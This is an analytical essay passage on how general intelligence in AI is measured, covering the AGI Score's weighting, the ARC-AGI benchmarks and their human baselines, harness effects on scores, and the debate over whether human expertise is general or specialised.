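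Good basic abilities are a sign that a person can learn a new field, but they may not be a sign that an AI system can. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that no healthy adult has.

### Who chooses the abilities and weights

Using an existing theory gives some protection against choosing abilities to suit a favourite system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the list of ten abilities was settled before anyone looked at the results, so a developer cannot drop one without openly revising the definition. But the paper also distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed independently of the debate about AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight the scores and certify a result.

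Those later decisions matter a lot. McGrew's earlier list has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. That choice is defensible, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement, so a program with no body could get at most 50% however well it reasoned. The AGI Score also leaves out domain-specific knowledge, which is the ability on McGrew's list closest to professional expertise.

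With equal weights, the score depends on which abilities the list treats as separate. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are three of the ten abilities and supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. DeepMind's list has no separate faculty for any of them and counts factual knowledge as part of memory. If the AGI Score treated the three as a single ability, it would average eight abilities and GPT-5 would score 47%. DeepMind also does not count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware. Removing speed from the AGI Score would raise GPT-5's score to 60%.

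The weights within each ability are even more debatable. Planning gets one point out of a hundred, the same as judging simple musical patterns, while transcribing speech gets four. Few employers would weight these abilities this way. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one of many reasonable sets.

People want AI systems for different purposes, so no formula for combining the scores can settle these questions. A profile lets readers choose the weights themselves. For example, GPT-5's zero for rhythm is irrelevant to someone who wants help editing reports, but its zero for storing memories would matter in a project lasting several months.

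## ARC-AGI: testing how well new tasks are learned

GPT-5's full marks for mathematics on the AGI Score show what it can do, but not how much training it needed. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019, are meant to measure learning itself, using puzzles that neither the system nor its developer has seen before. They are the strongest candidate for a single test of generality, because a system that could learn any field as quickly as people do would not need a separate test in each one.

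### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If an Italian speaker and a Japanese speaker reach the same level of Spanish after 100 hours of lessons each, the Japanese speaker has learned more efficiently, having started with less relevant knowledge. If the Japanese speaker had needed 300 hours, we would have to decide how many hours of lessons knowing Italian is worth to compare them. Chollet considers such calculations impractical and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

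The definition also accounts for how far a new task differs from what the system has already practised. A system that only repeats a practised skill gets no credit, however well it performs.

Chollet illustrates the point with chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong human player must have used a more general ability to learn the game. A program may instead owe its strength to its programmers or to an enormous number of practice games, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. In the extreme case, a program could store millions of situations with a good response to each, and respond to a new situation as it would to the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game without getting any better at learning new ones.

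Human experts also rely on a store of this kind. The French Defence specialist's 200-point advantage comes mostly from patterns and ideas learned over years. To measure learning ability, a test has to make that store useless, so Chollet's puzzles assume only what people know from early childhood. They involve objects that move and touch, small numbers, simple shapes and the idea of pursuing a goal, but no words and no pictures of real things.

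*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports the definition but expresses doubt that it captures everything people mean by intelligence. That doubt seems reasonable, because a patient would rather see an experienced cardiologist who learns slowly than a brilliant student who has never heard of the disease.

### Working through a puzzle

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks. Each shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, then a new input grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing output, including choosing its size. Every cell must be right, and Chollet originally allowed three attempts.

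In one of his examples, a red shape moves towards a blue shape until they touch. Suppose the red shape moves three cells to the right in the first pair. Both "move the red shape three cells to the right" and "move the red shape until it touches the blue one" fit this pair. If the red shape moves five cells down in the second pair, only the rule about touching fits both pairs. The test-taker then applies that rule to the new grid, where the blue shape might be on the left.

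To solve this, a person has to see a patch of coloured cells as an object, recognise the same object in the output and think of contact as a reason to stop. Knowing about cardiology or chess openings doesn't help. Other tasks involve completing a symmetrical pattern or finding the most common shape. Each task has its own rule, so memorising the answers to published tasks helps little, and the official scores come from unpublished tasks.

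ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in a single task. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and about five minutes to solve one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click cells, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basic controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

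### What "humans can solve it" means

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the tasks. This means that for every task, somebody in a small group solved it.

| Version | What at least some people solved | What an average person solved |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | At least one of about ten people solved 98.8% of tasks | not shown |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved every task | 60% of tasks |
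| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two of about ten people completed every game | 42% of attempts at the public games |

The evidence that people could solve the first version's tasks originally came from three people with high IQs. Each task was solved by at least one of them. *H-ARC* (2024), by LeGris and colleagues, later gave the published tasks to ordinary people recruited online and allowed them three attempts at each. More than 90% of the tasks were solved by at least three people.

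For the second version, the foundation tested 407 people in person. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that they succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, though many of those attempts were at items the foundation left out of the final benchmark. The foundation usually gives 60% as the average person's score on the benchmark.

For the third version, the foundation tested games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two people independently completed every level the first time they saw it, and it dropped or revised games that were too hard. The 100% figure is therefore partly a result of selection. It is also a pooled score, like the combined score of the eight mathematics teams on FrontierMath. If only one person in five could complete a game, there would still be a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers would complete it.

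The game-by-game results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show how much people differ. All ten people who played one of the 25 public games completed it, but only two of 14 completed another. Altogether, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The unpublished games are harder, so their completion rate may well be lower.

Some of these failures were probably due to impatience. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20 minutes per game. They also earned only $5 for each game they completed, on top of a fee of at least $115. Even so, the results show that ordinary people can learn these games without training, but not that any ordinary person can learn all of them.

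### How the games are scored

The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a system needs, because an action is a unit of experience. If $h$ is the median number of actions among people who completed a level and $a$ is the system's number, the score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. A system that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. Squaring the ratio punishes systems that find the answer by trying everything. Levels that the system doesn't complete score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first provides only 1/21 of the score, so a system that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score just under 5%.

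The median leaves out people who got stuck on a level, so a score of 100% is better than the average person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### Scores from March to September 2026

| Date | Model | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
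| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The launch score of 0.50% means that the best model could not match people even on the easy first levels. This figure reflects a later change to the scoring, which now compares systems with the median human player. The foundation first used the second-best player, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score as 0.37%.

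The two scores for Astra come from the same model and the same unpublished games, but different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it writes, so the model may have to work out parts of the game again. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves that reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. OpenAI uses the same kind of memory management in its own products.

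A human player using the standard harness would have to forget everything after each move except what was in a notebook. The difference between this setup and the Provider Adapter matters more than the model's reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

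TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games, and similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol only from 13.3% to 38.3% on the easier public set. Astra's 99.9% required both the better model and the better memory. But TNW is right that people should not compare that score with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, both on the standard harness.

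A harness written for particular games is different. One that researchers at Duke University built raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence behind the first result was the researchers'. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

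By that standard, 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra as people use it, while 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. The higher score is also a fairer comparison with people, because human players could remember their earlier thoughts. Even the lower score, which came from harder games, is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only actions, not computation.

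ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two scores.

### Practising for tasks that nobody can practise

Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good benchmark should be one that nobody can practise for. The early versions of ARC-AGI no longer meet that requirement. On ARC-AGI-1, the winning competition entry solved about 20% of the unpublished tasks in 2020, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

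The foundation believes some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent and attempt millions of them, then check its answers automatically and train it on the reasoning that succeeded. The trained model would never have seen the test puzzles but would have seen something close to most of them. One clue is that when the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC tasks use for those numbers.

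This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much practice raised its score. It still weakens the comparison with people, who saw the puzzles for the first time and had not practised on a million similar ones. ARC-AGI-3 counts the experience a system gets during a game but not the experience it had before, although both should count under Chollet's definition.

To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 of the 135 games and made the others different. Some results still suggest that models may have practised. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game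 that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. A similar comparison for Astra would be very informative, because a score of 99.9% is too close to the maximum for ARC-AGI-3 alone to distinguish a brilliant learner from a well-practised one.

### From puzzles to professions

Suppose that Astra really does learn the games as efficiently as people do. Would it also learn cardiology or contract law as efficiently?

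Chollet pointed out in 2019 that people's scores on intelligence tests resembling his puzzles predict their success at other mental tasks, and he suggested that a system built on the same basic knowledge as people might be useful for a similar range of tasks. He called these claims "highly speculative" and listed as one of the benchmark's weaknesses that nobody had established whether its scores predict anything else.

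Even in people, general ability only modestly predicts skill on the job. Among American military personnel, the correlation was about 0.2 after the first year. A correlation found in people may not hold for machines, which can reason well without being able to store new memories.

Learning a profession takes much longer than learning a game. The median successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took people 8.1 minutes, whereas a doctor spends years learning a specialty and has to remember it afterwards. A game also shows the result of each move at once, while a doctor may never find out whether a diagnosis was right. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that "skill acquisition" in ARC means working out a rule within one task, not continued learning. It also raises the question of whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related ones, as a doctor has to apply lessons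 from one patient to others.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and reliable feedback, while human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the field. The claim about people is too strong. The social psychologists who studied a memory problem reasoned almost perfectly by general standards, yet reached the right answer less reliably than memory researchers. If people's reasoning also depends on what they know, a test that removes the need for that knowledge leaves out much of what makes someone good at a profession.

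Some evidence suggests that scores on the early versions indicated wider usefulness. For several years, language models grew larger and improved on most benchmarks but stayed poor at ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering, and models of that kind went on to do well as programming tools. The foundation considers this a successful prediction, but it is only one episode, and programming suits such models for another reason, since a computer can check whether code works.

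Chollet also suggested a more direct test, in which developers train a system on one video game and an independent examiner measures how much practice it needs to master related games that the developers did not know about. The same design could work for professions. An examiner could invent the legal code of an imaginary country and measure how many cases human lawyers and AI systems need before they can advise on it competently, and how much they remember a month later.

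### A necessary condition

Dhar and colleagues object more directly that ARC scores do not track what people want from a model. They plotted several models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 beside their results on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences. The trends differed, and a model that did better on ARC was not always better liked. ARC scores also did not match results on answering questions, extracting information from text and solving programming problems. Dhar and colleagues conclude that developers should measure performance across many tasks instead of looking for intelligence.

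The evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion. The argument relies on comparing the shapes of a few graphs, without a correlation coefficient in the main text, and comparing only a handful of leading models can hide a relationship that is clear over a wider range. People's preferences are also an odd standard for judging a test of learning, since people may like an answer for its tone or layout. But the evidence does count against using an ARC score to choose a model for everyday work.

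*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes language models that scored above 90% on many tests of knowledge but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and concludes that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are independent challenges. Opus 5 has since scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, which largely closes the gap between the scores, though developers may have worked on each challenge separately.

Defenders of the benchmark reply that they never meant a high score to prove generality. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Such a system would have to learn these games, so one that fails them isn't AGI. When the foundation announced the ARC-AGI-3 preview in 2025, it wrote of the gap between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI" (quoted in The Decoder). A system that passes has met one requirement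 for AGI but may not meet the others.

This is a good answer to Dhar and colleagues. An eye test for pilots is useful even though it doesn't predict which pilots passengers like best. The foundation had said at the launch in March that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this answer was not an excuse invented after Astra's success.

If passing is only a necessary condition for general intelligence, however, the test becomes much less informative once systems pass it. In March, a score of 0.50% was strong evidence that the leading models lacked something most people have. Astra's score of 99.9% in September removed one reason for denying that it is general, but gave only limited support to the claim that it is.

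Whether the condition is necessary also depends on what "a human" means. Most attempts at the public games failed, but that doesn't mean those players lacked general intelligence. A system as general as one ordinary person could also fail many of the games. It would need to match the typical successful player on every game only if it were supposed to learn whatever any person can learn.

ARC Prize intends to keep making new versions of ARC-AGI, and is considering tests of open-ended invention and of systems that improve themselves. If its designers can still find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and the best AI systems don't, the systems lack some ability that people have. Developers cannot prepare a system for a test that does not exist yet, so if the designers try hard and repeatedly fail to find such tasks, that would be better evidence of generality than a perfect score on any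 one version.

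## Whether human specialisation undermines the idea of general intelligence

Most of these tests compare AI systems with people, whether typical adults, panels of specialists or whoever solved a puzzle. If people are themselves narrow specialists, they may be the wrong standard of generality. One might conclude that a machine doesn't need general ability either, since a large enough collection of narrow skills would match anything people do, or that researchers should stop aiming for generality. Both conclusions conflict with a more traditional view, that human intelligence is distinguished by its ability to apply a few ideas widely.

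### A few ideas that solve many problems

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defends the traditional view. Its main example is the inverse square law. Light from a lamp spreads over a larger and larger sphere. At twice the distance, the sphere's surface is four times as large, so the light is a quarter as strong. Sound, gravity and the force between electric charges weaken in the same way. Someone who understands the law for light can apply it to sound with little extra learning.

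Their argument about AI has three premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problem quickly and cheaply by reusing and adapting a small number of ideas.
2. A collection of separate capabilities, each built for its own kind of problem, doesn't have that ability, however large it is.
3. Nobody has shown that language models are more than such a collection.

They conclude that nobody has shown language models to be intelligent. A pocket calculator illustrates the second premise. It contains several clever methods and is better at arithmetic than any mathematician, but it cannot adapt any of them to a new purpose. Mathematicians often calculate badly but are good at seeing that two problems are really the same.

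The third premise is the most open to new evidence. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like one compact idea used for many predictions, though another study described it as a large collection of rules of thumb. GPT-6 Astra's efficient learning of the ARC-AGI-3 games is stronger evidence against the premise, though practice on similar games could explain some of that efficiency.

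Krakauer and colleagues also point to how quickly people learn from explanations. In one experiment, monkeys and people learned two sets of paired symbols. Both species can form the same pattern of brain activity to track which set is in use, but monkeys need long trial and error, while people can do it within minutes if somebody explains the task. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated this in a language model. Language models do change their behaviour when a user explains a task, so the missing evidence must concern what happens inside them.

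Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument that we judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and should do the same for AI. Krakauer and colleagues reasonably reply that a system with an enormous store of examples could behave well without having any of the underlying ideas. But that reply only applies to tasks that resemble the stored examples. Good behaviour on really new problems would be evidence of reusable ideas even if nobody looked inside the system.

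### A collection of experts

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, thinks this standard would exclude most human thought. His argument also has three premises:

1. Human experts are intelligent.
2. Their expertise consists mostly of a huge store of field-specific patterns, not of ideas that transfer between fields.
3. If stored patterns of this kind count as intelligence in people, they should also count in machines.

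He concludes that an "archipelago of experts", a system of millions of narrow modules, would be a general intelligence even if no idea connected the modules. One module might diagnose eye diseases, another read legal documents and another organise deliveries.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the third is only a demand for fairness. Kilov therefore concentrates on the second, starting with experiments on how rarely people apply an idea from one field in another.

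### The general and the tumour

In the radiation problem, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of this without help. When the psychologist Karl Duncker gave the problem to 42 people, only two solved it, both after prompting.

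Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story that contained the idea needed to solve the radiation problem. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined and a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups, which converge on the fortress by different roads. The students then tried to solve the problem, sometimes with a hint that the story might help.

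| What students did with the story | Hint | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Read it | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Read it, in a larger experiment | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Memorised it with two unrelated stories | Yes | 11 of 12 |
| Memorised it with two unrelated stories | No | 3 of 15 |
| Memorised it alone, before seeing the problem | No | 7 of 17 |
| Memorised it alone, after a first attempt at the problem | No | 7 of 20 |
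| Never saw it | No | 0 of 10 and 4 of 50 |

The 76% includes some partial solutions. Of the three students who succeeded without a hint after memorising three stories, two gave only partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the connection. Bauernschmidt later repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped significantly.

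Kilov takes these results to show that people are surprisingly bad at reasoning by analogy. They are certainly bad at noticing that an analogy is available. But a hint that didn't explain how the story was relevant was enough for most students to apply an idea from warfare to medicine. These students had the ability that Krakauer and colleagues consider the mark of intelligence, but often failed to use it without the hint.

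We can also learn little about experts from these experiments. The students had come across the general's idea once, but an experienced surgeon or engineer has used the main ideas of their field hundreds of times. In the experiments without a hint, the students had read the idea as part of a memory test, which may have led them to concentrate on the wording. Gick and Holyoak themselves warned against generalising from one problem and a few stories.

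A useful analogy can also narrow a person's thinking, as a familiar checkmate does in chess. In the larger experiment, students who had read about the general proposed an average of 1.2 other solutions to the radiation problem, compared with 2.1 for students who had read nothing.

Kilov's other example shows that people may fail to apply an analogy even when somebody points it out. Novick and Holyoak (1991) taught students to solve a problem about arranging plants in a garden, then gave them problems about a marching band and packets of cookies that needed the same method. The method is to find the smallest number that several others divide into evenly, then add a fixed remainder. For example, the smallest number of plants that leaves one over in rows of four, five or six is 61. Even when the researchers told students which numbers in the two problems matched, only 50% to 68% solved them.

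Kilov concludes that using an analogy requires field-specific knowledge, first to recognise the kind of problem and then to work out the details. This seems right, and it means that relying on a few ideas and relying on many patterns are less sharply opposed. A physicist, for example, needs both the inverse square law and a lot of experience with the situations in which it holds.

### Surgeons, radiologists and accountants

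Kilov's evidence about experts comes partly from research into keyhole surgery, in which surgeons operate through small cuts with long instruments. One study found no correlation between surgeons' scores on a virtual-reality simulator and either their years of practice or the number of keyhole operations they had done. Only previous experience with that simulator predicted their scores. Another study found that simulator scores were poor predictors of performance with patients.

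Years of practice are an imperfect measure of skill, so despite the first result, good surgeons may still do better than bad ones on the simulator. The wider evidence is also more mixed than Kilov suggests. *Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of experiments on surgical training, includes one that used the same simulator, MIST-VR. Simulator scores correlated with skill at operating on pigs, but practising on the simulator did not improve that skill. In another experiment, surgeons with simulator training made significantly fewer errors when removing patients' gallbladders.

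Small experiments make this literature hard to interpret. In *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance*, Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues (2021) had 12 trainee urologists remove a pig's kidney, some after practice on a simulator. The two groups differed significantly in efficiency, but not in the other four skills that observers scored or in the time they took. With only 12 people, the experiment could have missed quite large benefits.

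*Virtual Reality as an Affirmative Spin-Off to Laparoscopic Training*, another review, reports that skills from open surgery do not transfer to keyhole surgery, but that simulator practice helps in the operating theatre. Both findings fit the theory of identical elements, because simulator practice involves the same hand movements as keyhole surgery, while open surgery involves the same anatomy but different movements. Surgical skill is therefore narrow, as the theory predicts, but some of it transfers.

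Kilov's evidence about radiologists comes from Nodine and Krupinski (1998), who gave them picture puzzles such as *Where's Waldo?*, which involve finding a small cartoon figure in a crowd. The radiologists did no better than other people, so years of searching X-rays had not made them better at searching pictures in general. Because a crowded cartoon is very different from a chest X-ray, the result is good evidence against far transfer but weak evidence about transfer between related fields. Testing whether chest radiologists can find fractures would be more informative about that.

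Kilov also describes cases in which expertise seems to hurt performance. Expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. Bridge experts also struggled when the rules changed, but they still outplayed the novices. Kilov writes that chess experts missed a better solution that less experienced players found, but Bilalić and colleagues, whom he cites, found the opposite trend.

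One of Kilov's examples counts against his second premise. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could use a computer, and drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier. Kasparov said that the computer had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are weak evidence, but if Kasparov was right, much of his advantage came from calculation, which also works in unfamiliar positions, rather than from a store of patterns.

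### From human experts to a collection of modules

Kilov's choice of studies makes expertise look narrower than the full evidence does. He cites the comparison of neurologists and cardiologists but omits the better-designed experiment with heart and lung specialists. Doctors in that experiment were less accurate outside their specialties, which supports his case, but their reasoning hardly changed. He also omits the study in which psychologists working outside their own subfield matched memory researchers on general research skills. Those skills are neither patterns from one field nor a unifying law, so they don't fit well with either side of the dispute.

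Kilov argues that major discoveries, which might seem to be the best evidence for a few powerful ideas, depend largely on luck, since a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in a career. He compares successful scientists to people who happen to toss a lot of heads. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, he writes, about ten will get at least 15 heads. The correct number is about 207, which makes his point about luck slightly stronger. But the random timing of discoveries doesn't show that scientists are equally able. A scientist who produces an important paper one time in ten and another who does so one time in a hundred could both have their best paper at a random point in their careers.

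Kilov grants that people sometimes transfer ideas across fields and that the inverse square law is a real example. So he disagrees with Krakauer and colleagues mostly about how often this happens. Even rare transfers may matter a great deal, as this one did in physics.

Even if the second premise is true, and expertise is almost entirely stored patterns, the conclusion doesn't follow, because human experts also have the ability to learn. A cardiologist acquired those patterns by learning, and could have become a lawyer instead. Kilov's modules contain the results of learning, but he doesn't describe how the system would acquire a new module for a new field. If its developers have to build each one, the ability to learn is theirs rather than the system's.

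Problems that cross fields pose a related difficulty, because a collection of separate modules would need either a specialist for every useful combination of fields or some way of applying several modules to one problem. There are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 fields, and far more groups of three. A patient injured by a faulty machine at work might need a doctor, an engineer and a lawyer, and somebody has to realise that. Kilov could add a part that learns and coordinates, which would make the collection a more convincing general intelligence, but that part would have much of the general ability his argument was meant to make unnecessary.

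The rest of his argument still matters. A system can count as intelligent without solving every problem with an elegant idea, because people don't solve every problem that way either. We can't call a model unintelligent just because it relies on a thousand separate facts about tax law, since tax lawyers rely on such facts too.

### Whether people are general at all

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further. The authors, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue roughly as follows:

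1. A general intelligence could learn any task.
2. People learn well only tasks like those that mattered in human evolution, and perform poorly at others.
3. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat one that spreads itself over all of them.

The first two premises imply that people are not general. All three together imply that AI research should aim for specialised systems that learn useful tasks quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues call this goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, and would measure progress towards it by how fast a system acquires new skills.

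Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily, so they say he is good only by human standards. LeCun had made the same point in a podcast, adding that people lack the memory to explore many lines of play. But generality is about how many things people can learn, and this example is only about how well they can play one game. A person who learns chess, Spanish and plumbing has a wide range even if machines are better at all three. Their other example, echolocation, is better because people can hardly do it at all.

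Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but claims that the human brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares the brain in this respect to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He also finds it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

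Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is like a Turing machine, but argue that it wouldn't matter if it were, because real people have finite time, memory and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are missing.

A small calculation shows how tiny that fraction is. Suppose a doctor decides whether to treat patients on the basis of ten yes-or-no facts. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations of facts, and a rule has to say "treat" or "don't treat" for each of them. The number of possible rules is therefore

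$$2^{1024} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{308}$$

Most of these rules have no pattern, so learning one means memorising every combination. With 100 facts there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, too many for any brain or computer to store.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. In the example, even a doctor who knows the right decision for 1,023 combinations can't work out the last one, because two rules are still possible and they lead to opposite decisions about whether to treat. If every rule is equally likely, no method can do better than a guess.

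In real medicine, similar patients usually need similar treatment, and this regularity lets doctors and programs learn from experience. The theorem shows that a learner has to assume some regularity, which Hassabis accepts. But it doesn't rule out one system learning both medicine and law, because both fields contain regularities and may share some of them.

Neither side's sense of "general" is therefore much use for comparing real systems. If a general intelligence must learn patternless rules, nothing is general, including the programs that beat Carlsen. If it only has to be able to compute anything given unlimited time and memory, a 1980s home computer would qualify. Hassabis himself doesn't judge AI systems by that second standard. He described today's AI models as approximate Turing machines too, yet said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence,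 according to Fortune (2026). A more useful sense lies between these extremes and concerns how wide a range of real tasks a system can learn with a realistic amount of practice.

The third premise, about limited resources, depends on how much different tasks have in common. Suppose that learning any one field from scratch costs 1 unit of effort, and that a share $s$ of that effort goes into skills that every field needs. A system has to learn those skills only once, so learning $n$ fields costs

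$$C(n) = s + n(1-s)$$

Learning ten fields that have nothing in common takes 10 times as much training as learning one. If $s$ is 0.8, it takes only 2.8 times as much, because each field after the first needs a fifth of the training it would need alone. Kilov's archipelago corresponds to an $s$ close to 0, while the view of Krakauer and colleagues requires a high $s$. The formula leaves out negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a system worse at another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve or worsen performance, depending on whether the tasks share a structure or compete for the system's capacity.

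Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what specialisation can achieve, and say that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. The two tasks probably have little in common. Biology, physics and chemistry have more in common, and single models now do well on questions from all three. They would answer that many large models send different inputs to different internal parts, so their breadth comes from specialists inside one system. That may be so, but someone using the system still gets the breadth.

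The dispute is partly about words. Goldfeder and colleagues' definition requires a system to be "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and most people would call such a system general. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that their goal is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, and object mainly to the word "general" and to using people as the benchmark. They think the word is harmful because it encourages researchers to imitate human abilities and overlook useful tasks that people can't do.

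### Whether the causes of human gaps apply to AI

People probably specialise mainly because their time is limited. Someone who needs ten years to master a field can master about four in a 40-year career. A model can learn from texts on hundreds of fields in the same training run. A cardiologist's weakness in contract law is therefore no reason to expect the same weakness in a model that is good at cardiology.

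Missing knowledge can still cause gaps in AI systems, but in different areas than in humans. Models learn best what people have written down or what a computer can check. They learn less of what people pick up only on the job, such as how the parts of METR's software fit together.

Regression towards the mean applies to AI as much as to people. A developer that advertises its model's best benchmark result should expect a less impressive result on the next benchmark, even if the model has no particular weakness. Selection also affects both, since people choose fields that suit them and developers train models for the work that customers will pay for.

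Familiar patterns may mislead models much as they mislead chess players. Krakauer and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a model succeeds through a general ability, memorised examples or a shortcut that works only on the test. In several cases, later research found that an apparently new ability was less general and robust than it had seemed.

Models also have gaps that people don't have. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, said in 2026 that models were strong at programming and mathematics but still could not learn from experience. Almost everyone can learn from experience, so an examiner who passes a doctor doesn't need to check whether she will remember tomorrow what a colleague taught her today. Somebody evaluating an AI system for the same job does need to check this.

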